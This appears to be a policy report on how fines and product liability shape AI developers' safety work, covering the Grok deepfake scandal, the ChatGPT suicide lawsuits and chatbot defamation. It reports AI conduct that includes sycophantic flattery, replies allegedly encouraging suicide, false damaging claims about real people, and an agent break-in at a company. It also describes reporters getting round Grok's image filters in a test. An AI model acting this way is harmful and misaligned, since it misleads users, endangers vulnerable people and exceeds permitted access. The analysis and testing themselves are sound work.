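The largest privacy penalty so far came from the FTC. In July 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had deceived users about their control over their personal information, violating an order it had accepted in 2012. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, more than twice what the GDPR's 4% cap would have allowed. But investors had feared worse, and Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2% on the day newspapers reported the amount.

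The settlement came with a new order that lasts 20 years. Facebook had to:

- review the privacy risks of every new or modified product and document its decisions
- set up an independent privacy committee on its board
- have Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, certify compliance personally, with possible criminal penalties for a false statement
- submit to regular outside assessments that don't rely mainly on what its managers say
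- report incidents affecting 500 or more users to the FTC
- stop using phone numbers that people had supplied for account security to target advertisements.

The ban on using phone numbers deals with one known abuse, while the product reviews can catch problems the FTC hasn't thought of. The reviews are therefore closer to alignment work, provided that Facebook acts on the findings.

Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. It also reports that the number of people working mainly on privacy grew from a few hundred to more than 3,000. The spending exceeds the penalty, but the total doesn't separate money spent on redesigning systems from money spent on paperwork.

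Some evidence suggests that practice changed. In 2021 Facebook shut down the system that recognised faces in users' photographs and deleted the facial templates of more than a billion people. The FTC's order had required clear consent for new uses of facial recognition, but Facebook had also just paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data, so the order probably wasn't the only reason.

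Other evidence is less encouraging. In 2022 the news site Motherboard published an internal document in which Facebook's privacy engineers warned that the company lacked adequate control over how its systems used data. They doubted that it could reliably promise not to use certain kinds of data for certain purposes. Facebook replied that the document didn't cover all its controls. In 2023 the FTC said that the outside assessor had found serious gaps in the new programme, and accused Meta of breaking the order. Meta disputed this. Much of the specific misconduct the FTC alleged had begun before the new order took effect, but the assessor's findings concerned the new programme, on which Meta had spent billions.

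It's hard to separate the effect of the $5 billion penalty from that of the order. The penalty was for past conduct, so Facebook owed the same amount whether or not it improved afterwards, and only the order required changes. But Facebook had already been under a privacy order since 2012, with outside assessments but no fine, and the FTC concluded that it had broken that order. The $5 billion showed that breaking the new one could be very expensive. The new order was also stricter, and Facebook faced the GDPR and a good deal of bad publicity, so the penalty doesn't account for all of the later spending.

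Amazon's case in Luxembourg separates the two a little better. In 2021 the data protection regulator fined Amazon €746 million over its targeted advertising and ordered it to comply with the law. CNPD (2026), a statement by the regulator, reports that Amazon had complied by the time of the appeal hearing. In March 2026 the court upheld most of the regulator's findings but annulled the fine, because the regulator hadn't properly considered whether Amazon was negligent. The regulator is now preparing a new decision, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026). So Amazon changed its practices before its appeal was decided, when it might still have had to pay the fine.

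Ireland's High Court upheld TikTok's €530 million fine for transferring users' data to China but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending the transfers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). TikTok could end up paying the fine without having to stop the transfers.

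## Did product liability make firms develop safer products?

The studies of data protection fines didn't measure firms' research, but economists have studied it more directly under product liability, which requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products. American firms have faced many of these claims since the 1970s, long enough to show whether they invented safer products or simply sold fewer products.

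### Liability and research budgets

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s to see whether those with higher likely injury costs spent a larger share of their sales on research and development. They estimated these injury costs from the firms' liability insurance costs.

It did, up to a point. At the average liability cost in the sample, product liability raised firms' research spending relative to sales by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent $100 million a year would have spent $115 million. The effect was stronger for product research than for research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if firms were worried about claims that their designs were unsafe.

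The effect turned negative when liability costs were very high relative to sales, according to Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012). The contraceptive Copper-7, for example, had high liability costs. Its maker, G. D. Searle, spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending itself against four lawsuits, while the product's annual sales were $11 million, according to the economics website Econlib. Legal defence alone cost about 14% of sales, and Searle stopped selling the product.

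The correlation doesn't prove that liability caused the extra research. Viscusi reports that industries with many patents have higher liability costs relative to sales, and suspects that courts dislike novel technology. If so, inventive firms would pay more for insurance, and the correlation could appear even if liability had no effect on their research. He accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate.

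Changes in state law offer a better test of causation. Some American states cap what patients can win for pain and suffering when a doctor injures them. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, compared patents for medical instruments across states and years between 1985 and 2005. Patenting was about 14% lower where a cap was in force, and most of the decline came after five years. Since a cap reduces liability, this suggests that liability encouraged invention.

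The likely explanation is that doctors who worry about lawsuits buy equipment that makes mistakes less likely, such as a device that positions a patient so that a breathing tube goes in quickly. A cap makes them worry less, so inventors have a smaller market. Consistent with this, the fall in patents was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and statistically insignificant in dentistry and optics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments didn't fall, so a general slump in invention is an unlikely cause. Caps also had no significant effect on the most or least cited patents, so the lost inventions were probably of middling importance.

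A hospital that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes should likewise want a more reliable one, but it may struggle to tell how often the chatbot is wrong, whereas a surgeon can try out an instrument. In the economic model of AI errors discussed earlier, a developer invested nothing when the professional alone was liable and couldn't observe the tool's accuracy.

### A supplier that couldn't fix the fault

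Liability had the opposite effect on medical implants. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading maker of jaw implants, which surgeons considered state of the art. The implants failed in many patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had earned a few thousand dollars from supplying a raw material for the implants. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million (Galasso and Luo, *Punishing Robots*, 2019).

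Other suppliers of polymers and silicone decided that implants weren't worth the risk, and many stopped supplying makers of any kind of implant. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) measured the effect by comparing implant patents with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had safety scandals of their own. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others.

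The shortage of materials seems to have been the main cause of the decline in patenting, rather than patients losing confidence in implants. Patenting by American firms fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which faced similar changes in demand but could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers.

The suppliers' own patenting didn't fall, even at DuPont. Implants were such a small part of their business that they could leave the market without changing their research plans. In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

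Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI, where a few large companies supply many small ones. A developer that had to pay for every failure of every app built on its model might refuse to license the model to therapy or medical start-ups. But unlike DuPont, which had no control over Vitek's designs, an AI developer trained the model and may be the only company able to correct it. An exemption like the one Congress gave polymer suppliers would remove the incentive to do alignment research from the company best placed to do it.

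### While the lawsuits last

The studies so far mostly concern the risk of lawsuits. In a later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 to see what happened after large groups of patients sued. Firms must submit an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for nearly all new devices of any significant risk, so the applications show when firms introduce new products.

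In product categories where a firm was sued at some point, it applied to sell at least one new device in 37% of the years without active litigation. During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, that share fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Applications from rivals selling the same kind of device also fell, by about half as much. Firms' applications in their other product categories didn't fall, and applications in the affected categories recovered around the second year after the litigation ended.

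Patenting didn't fall during litigation, and if anything it rose. Firms also became more likely to patent inventions related to safety, which Galasso and Luo identified by looking for words such as "reliable" or "failure" in patent titles and abstracts. The devices that firms introduced during and after litigation led to fewer reports of injury and death, and such reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. The firms seem to have continued their research, directed more of it at safety, and waited to sell the resulting devices.

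The safety findings are less certain than the fall in applications. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so injuries could have fallen partly because fewer patients used the devices. Mass litigation was also rare, affecting only 28 of 2,089 product categories.

### Did accidents fall?

More research doesn't necessarily lead to fewer injuries. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, reviewed studies of accident rates during the decades when American product lawsuits multiplied. They found no measurable improvement in safety in any of the three industries that researchers had studied closely:

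- **Small aircraft.** The industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates had been falling for decades, and they fell more slowly once manufacturers faced strict liability.
- **Cars.** A statistical study of road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found essentially no effect of liability. Five case studies, including one of the exploding fuel tanks in the Ford Pinto, concluded that carmakers had responded mainly to regulators and to fears for their reputation, although lawsuits may have hastened some improvements.
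- **A childhood vaccine.** Lawsuits over the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Critics point out that regulation and other things were changing in the same years, and that a modest benefit could be too small to show up in national accident statistics. These industries are also unusual because aircraft buyers care a great deal about crashes and regulators supervise all three products closely, so lawsuits may have done little more to improve safety. Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to be more useful where customers and regulators don't notice the danger.

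They say this is less likely for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch those closely. That would apply to ChatGPT when it gives a teenager obviously dangerous advice. But they make an exception for harm that is hard to trace to its source. A chatbot's flattery could cause a lot of harm of this kind, though few of the victims would sue.

### Why the results differ

The studies of innovation look contradictory until one asks who faced the liability and what they could do about it.

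| Who faced the change in liability | What they could do about the risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers with moderate insurance costs | Redesign their products | More research spending |
| Doctors protected by caps on damages | Buy safer equipment, though they now had less reason to | About 14% fewer device patents |
| Polymer suppliers after Vitek's bankruptcy | Little except stop selling | 36% fewer implant patents, but no fall in their own |
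| Device makers during lawsuits | Redesign, but at some legal risk | Fewer new products, but no fall in patenting |

Moderate liability encouraged research when the people facing it could reduce the danger by redesigning a product or paying for a better one, neither of which DuPont could do.

The size of the liability matters because a firm can avoid it by leaving the market. Suppose a product earns $10 million a year before liability costs of $4 million. Research costing $1.5 million a year would halve those costs, saving $2 million, so the firm pays for it. If liability costs were $30 million, halving them would still leave $15 million, more than the product earns, so the firm would withdraw it. The firm would stay only if it expected research to reduce liability much further. If the same spending removed 80% of the liability, $6 million would remain and the firm would make $2.5 million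 a year. When penalties are very high, modest safety research is therefore not worth funding, and a firm must either achieve a large safety improvement or withdraw the product.

Timing accounts for the remaining difference. A firm that fears future lawsuits can prevent them by improving its next product. Once patients have sued over an old product, improving it can't undo their injuries, and the lawsuits take up money and managers' attention. Galasso and Luo conclude that liability may encourage innovation before litigation, even though innovation slows during it.

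These results are the best available reason to think that financial liability could increase alignment research, but they don't show that it would. Patents and research spending can go towards better guards for dangerous machines as easily as towards machines that don't need guards.

### Was a safer design possible?

American product law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in a particular unit, such as a badly welded bicycle frame. A failure to warn means the manufacturer didn't give adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger. A design defect makes a product dangerous even when the factory builds it as planned.

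The usual test for a design defect, as Polinsky and Shavell summarise it, is whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design that was not excessively costly. A fine per incident depends only on what happened and how often, whereas a court applying the design test must examine how the product works and how else it could have worked. A developer may therefore have to defend how it trained the model as well as the answer the model gave.

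A successful design claim could also leave a firm with more than one payment to make. Every unit has the same design, so if one is defective, the rest potentially are too. If the man with the sleeping tablets proves that his chatbot's training made it dangerously agreeable, other people injured by the same model can make the same argument. Blocking answers about sedatives would not protect the developer from a claim by someone the model had encouraged to stop taking insulin.

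The test can also become stricter for the whole industry as technology improves. Suppose no developer knows how to reduce sycophancy without making a model unpleasantly contrary. A plaintiff then can't point to a safer design, and the claim will probably fail. If a developer or a university later finds a method that works at reasonable cost, plaintiffs can use it as evidence against every company that still sells the old kind of model.

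As under negligence, companies have a stronger reason to adopt a good method than to invent one. An inventor may still gain if it can license the method or if the new standard costs its rivals more than it costs the inventor.

The safer design can also be a simple addition. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a lawnmower throws out stones, and the threat of a design claim might lead the manufacturer to add a shield over the blades. An output filter is a similar addition. In the sleeping tablets case, the man's lawyer would find it easier to show that a filter would have caught the answer than that different training would have produced a better one. The design test pushes a developer towards research mainly when a cheap filter is already in place and people are still getting hurt.

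### Reasons not to find out

A company facing lawsuits may prefer not to do research that could prove a safer design was possible. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, argues that firms will avoid research that could hurt them in court, even if products become less safe in the long run.

US federal courts generally don't allow plaintiffs to use a later repair as proof that the original product was defective, but they can admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the manufacturer disputes this. State rules vary. According to Galasso and Luo, lawyers advise device makers to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, and people in the industry confirmed that firms worry about this.

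Suppose a developer could spend $2 million investigating whether its model gives dangerously agreeable medical advice. It thinks there is a 50% chance of finding a serious fault. Fixing the fault would prevent $20 million in future claims, but the findings would add $30 million to what it expects to pay in lawsuits already under way. The investigation would lose the developer an expected $7 million. Without the pending lawsuits, it would gain an expected $8 million. A developer that cared only about money would wait for the lawsuits to end, even though people would be hurt in the meantime.

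Lawyers also look for cases in public records. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA received 5.8 million reports of device problems through a programme that didn't make them public. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but not as hidden reports increased. Companies therefore have a financial reason to want safety information kept private.

The device makers, however, kept doing research and patenting safety inventions through years of litigation, although they delayed new products. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the Mackinac Center's argument. But a company can patent a solution without admitting that anyone got hurt. An internal test showing that a model encourages self-harm in one conversation in 5,000 is much more damaging than a patent, so AI developers may have more to fear from their own research than device makers did.

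### Is a chatbot a product?

A design-defect claim requires a product, and American courts have traditionally distinguished products from ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the book's contents weren't a product, though it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product.

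The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claims. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it.

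The line she drew matters for alignment. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app, but a chatbot's habit of agreeing with a suicidal teenager is harder to classify. The family can say the habit is a result of training and present in every conversation, while the company can say the complaint is about what the chatbot said. Product liability will mostly encourage age checks, parental controls and reporting buttons if courts accept the company's view, but it could also encourage changes to the training objective if they accept the family's.

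The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was covered. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for it.

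Under the Directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Several provisions should make this easier to prove in cases involving AI. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale while it still controls the software, for example through updates. If a start-up builds an app on a developer's defective model, the injured person can claim compensation from either company, so the developer can't rely on the start-up to pay it.

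The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. So the man with the sleeping tablets could claim, but someone who lost their savings because a chatbot flattered them about a restaurant could not.

Under the European test, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Unlike under the American test, the claimant doesn't have to identify a better design. A developer could therefore be liable for a fault that nobody yet knows how to fix, which gives it a reason to look for a solution. But under the Directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's discovery should raise the standard less directly than in America.

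Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can exclude this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. Researchers have published a lot about sycophancy, so a developer that declined to test for it could hardly use this defence. A developer might still benefit from not investigating a fault that nobody else has noticed.

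However, European product liability law may not cover harmful advice either. In 2021, the EU's highest court considered the case of a reader who had a painful reaction after following an Austrian newspaper column. The column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, and the new Directive's introductory text likewise says that information isn't a product. Developers will probably argue that a chatbot's medical advice is like the horseradish column. Their case looks weaker than the newspaper's, because software composed the advice and the Directive covers software, but the courts haven't decided yet.

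## How have AI developers responded to lawsuits and fines so far?

Developers have already changed their chatbots in response to lawsuits, investigations and threats of both, although courts are still deciding whether a chatbot's advice counts as a product. Most of these changes came before the developer had paid anything, and usually while journalists and politicians were also criticising it, so it is hard to tell how much the prospect of paying mattered. It is much easier to identify what kind of change each developer made.

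### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his company SpaceX now owns. On 29 December 2025, Musk's social network X launched a feature that let users edit photographs posted there by telling Grok what to change. Many told it to undress people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged 65% of a sample of 20,000 Grok images to be sexualised, according to PPC Land (2026). The group estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million such images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

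X and xAI made four changes in January 2026:

- On 4 January, by its own account, xAI added filters that rejected requests for sexualised images of minors.
- On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers.
- On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating images of real people in underwear or bikinis in places where such images are illegal.
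- On 20 January, again by its own account, xAI strengthened its safeguards against nudity and against altering existing images.

The British regulator Ofcom first contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users (Ofcom, 2026). The subscribers-only rule came on the day of the deadline, though xAI says it introduced its first filter on 4 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by then, and that California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, hours before X's largest set of changes.

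X justified limiting Grok's image generation to subscribers as a way to stop anonymous abuse. The rule might deter users who fear the police, but it does not make Grok less likely to undress someone in an image when asked. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, Nolan (2026) reports complaints that the rule was "insulting" and "not effective".

The regional block is an even clearer case of output suppression, because the same request for a picture of the same woman could succeed in one country and fail in another, depending on local law. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin found in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that American users of the separate Grok app could still make such images after the announcement.

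### Did Grok's filters work?

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other, made up stories in which the person pictured hadn't consented, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. In mid-January, around the time of X's announcement, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, including 17 in which the reporters had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In late January it complied with 29 of 43.

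That is a fall from 82% to 67%, which could easily be chance in samples this small. The reporters did notice that Grok's public account on X no longer produced the same flood of images, so X had mostly fixed the publicly visible part of the problem.

The reporters also tried the same or nearly the same prompts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which refused. xAI therefore didn't need a research breakthrough to make Grok behave better, since its competitors' models already declined when a user said the subject would be humiliated. A lawyer could cite those models as examples of a feasible safer design. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at rivals had dozens.

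xAI also had commercial reasons to be permissive. Former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk was pushing to increase the time users spent with Grok, and that the company had relaxed its rules on training with sexual material. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December.

After the scandal, xAI tried to recruit more safety staff. One of the advertised jobs involved building models to detect and deal with prohibited content in areas such as spam and child safety, which is an investment in better filters rather than in alignment.

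### A penalty for failing to fix it

The Dutch charity Offlimits took X and xAI to court in February 2026. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that Grok did not permit anyone to create sexual images of real people without their consent. On 9 March, while the two sides were meeting to discuss the case, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real man.

On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court banned Grok from producing sexual deepfakes of people living in the Netherlands and child sexual abuse material there. Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the companies had failed to show that their safeguards were effective. They had to prevent unlawful outputs even though users typed the requests.

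Each of the three companies named in the order faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. They would reach the limit after 100 days and owe €30 million in total, a modest sum for Musk's companies. The penalty depends on what Grok can still do, which an outsider can test, so announcing another filter wouldn't stop the penalty unless the filter works. However, the companies could also comply by withdrawing Grok's image tools from Dutch users.

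The case also exposed a legal obstacle to testing. The companies admitted that they hadn't tried prompts mentioning children's ages, because creating the resulting images would be illegal. The court thought this was hard to reconcile with their claim that Grok couldn't produce such material. A developer can't establish that a safeguard works without trying to defeat it, so a law that also makes the test illegal makes the model harder to fix.

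Ofcom and the European Commission could impose much larger fines, but neither has reached a decision. In October, Ofcom narrowed its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) to X's duties on illegal content. It had discovered that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X, a fault not directly related to Grok. X fixed the fault immediately, and Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation for the time being, without making any finding against X.

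The European Commission announced an investigation into whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), she points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. If the Commission fines X for that omission, the cheapest remedy would be a better report, although X would then find it harder to justify ignoring the risks it had reported.

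In the newest cases, the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under state consumer-protection laws on 23 November 2026. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026), Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users. The companies' AI subsidiary replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

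### ChatGPT and users in distress

A filter is poorly suited to the problem OpenAI faced, because a flat refusal could leave someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts worse off. The model has to recognise the danger, reply carefully without encouraging suicide, and steer the person towards help, sometimes over weeks of conversation.

The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose death New York legislators later cited, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the product never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

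On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a statement about users in crisis, acknowledging that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that the model's safety training could weaken over long ones. For instance, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later.

In September 2025 OpenAI launched parental controls, which let parents link their account to their teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, turn off features, and receive a warning if the system detects acute distress. It also began sending sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they answer. In January 2026 it began rolling out software that estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter rules if so. It launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026.

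Most of this is access control, which can't do much to protect adults, and adults make up a good share of the people allegedly harmed. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. Four were over suicides, and three of the four people who died were adults.

The retraining that OpenAI announced in October 2025 went further. More than 170 mental health specialists helped the company define good replies, produce examples and grade the model's answers. OpenAI then used this material to train an updated GPT-5, and tested it on conversations chosen to be difficult.

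| Kind of conversation | Earlier GPT-5: replies that met the standard | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and graded them automatically, so the table is best read as evidence of what the company was trying to change. The specialists agreed with each other about a given reply only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that the update reduced bad replies in real use by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was over a million people a week, so even a low failure rate would affect many of them.

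This retraining is the most substantial response to a lawsuit among the cases here. It changed the model's behaviour for everyone, and OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for its future models. But people had already complained publicly about all three subjects, and some had sued. The results don't show whether the updated model would be any franker about subjects that hadn't drawn complaints, such as a user's plan to invest in a brother-in-law's restaurant.

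OpenAI had done some work on that more general fault earlier, without being prompted by a lawsuit. In April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that they mocked it, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its tests before release hadn't measured sycophancy, so it promised to add that check. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, compared with GPT-4o.

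So the change that came closest to correcting a general cause had begun before the Raine family sued. Embarrassment and unhappy customers seem to have been enough to start it. But customers can also oppose such changes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users who missed the older model's warmth complained, and within days the company brought it back for paying subscribers. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

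### What the states want from OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Four more private plaintiffs sued the same day, with help from a legal group that had already brought a dozen cases. California sued in November over a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company.

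The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying its products were safe when they weren't. They allege that the products encouraged suicide and violence, supported users' delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulates people into using ChatGPT more.

If the states win their deception claims, OpenAI could either make ChatGPT as safe as it said it was or stop saying so. New warnings and more cautious advertising would cost far less than retraining, but ChatGPT would still give the man with the sleeping tablets the same bad advice. A settlement could prevent this by requiring specific improvements, as Meta's did.

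Two of the allegations go beyond individual harmful outputs. The states say OpenAI broke a promise to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. This is a rare attempt to hold a developer legally accountable for its investment in alignment, although a cautious company might respond by no longer making such promises. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

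In mid-October, these cases were still far from producing a payment. A single coordinated proceeding in California included many of the private cases, and courts in nine states were set to consider largely the same claims at the same time.

### Character.AI shuts out teenagers

Character.AI let people talk to invented personalities, such as a fictional hero or a sympathetic friend. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over the death of her son, in the case that later produced the ruling on whether a chatbot app is a product. The company's responses became more drastic as its legal position worsened:

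1. On the day she sued, Character.AI announced changes to its models for minors, better detection of harmful conversations and a reminder after an hour's use. It had also added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide helpline.
2. In December 2024, days after two families in Texas sued, it announced a separate model for under-18s, with classifiers checking both what teenagers wrote and what the model replied.
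3. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly summary of how long their children used the service and which characters they talked to.
4. In October 2025, after more lawsuits and a federal inquiry, it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations at all. The ban took full effect in late November.

The first two steps included changes to the model for minors. A year later the company removed the feature for everyone under 18, apparently because it had concluded that these steps weren't enough or that it couldn't prove they were. If the age checks worked, the ban protected children from the chatbot's replies, but it also took the service away from teenagers who had used it harmlessly. The product stayed much the same for adults. The company said under-18s were less than a tenth of its users, so it gave up relatively little business to avoid its most dangerous lawsuits.

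Character.AI announced its ban the day after two US senators proposed a law against AI companions for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. Only later, in January 2026, did Character.AI and Google agree to settle with families in four states, on terms they didn't disclose.

Along with the ban, Character.AI said it would set up and fund an independent, non-profit AI Safety Lab to work on alignment for entertainment products. Of these companies' responses to lawsuits, this plan came closest to an investment in alignment research. But Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and a struggling company is a poor source of long-term research funding. It may now be unable to pay damages as well. It is unclear how far the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, since the company also faced much richer competitors.

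### False statements about people

Language models sometimes invent damaging stories about real people. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal, when he was actually the whistleblower.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of Hood and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment case. The technology site Ars Technica found that the block applied in ChatGPT but not when programmers used OpenAI's models directly. The block was therefore an output filter, and the underlying model could presumably still generate the false claim.

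The filter also affects everyone else with the same name. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood couldn't get ChatGPT to finish a sentence about him. Many people share another blocked name, David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. The company didn't explain why it blocked most of the other names, but several belonged to people who had complained publicly about ChatGPT or asked for their data to be removed.

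OpenAI had an engineering reason to prefer blocking names. A language model has no single entry for a person's date of birth that someone could correct, as a database does, because what it has learned about a person is spread across many of its numerical parameters and mixed with everything else. Adding a name to a block list takes minutes, but training a model to decline to answer when it lacks information about a person is an unsolved research problem.

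European data protection law makes this difficult to defend, because it gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. The campaign group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him.

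In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, an ordinary citizen. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his sons, while correctly naming his home town and number of children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. Web search is a more useful fix than blocking because it supplies correct facts even about people who have never complained. But noyb argued that the model might still contain the false information, and asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to adjust the model.

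American defamation law has put less pressure on developers. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the story. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable developer would. The ruling gives other developers a reason to add such warnings whether or not their models become more accurate.

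Meta's dispute with Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, shows the limits of name-blocking. Meta's chatbot had falsely said he took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. After he complained, Meta stopped the chatbot from discussing him in text, but he said its voice feature kept repeating the claim. He sued in April 2025. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, publicly apologised and conceded that the company's fix hadn't addressed "the underlying problem". Under a settlement that August, Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on reducing political bias and errors in its AI.

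### Italy's ban and Italy's fine

Italy used both a ban and a fine against OpenAI, and the ban worked faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had added clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a step in which users confirmed their age.

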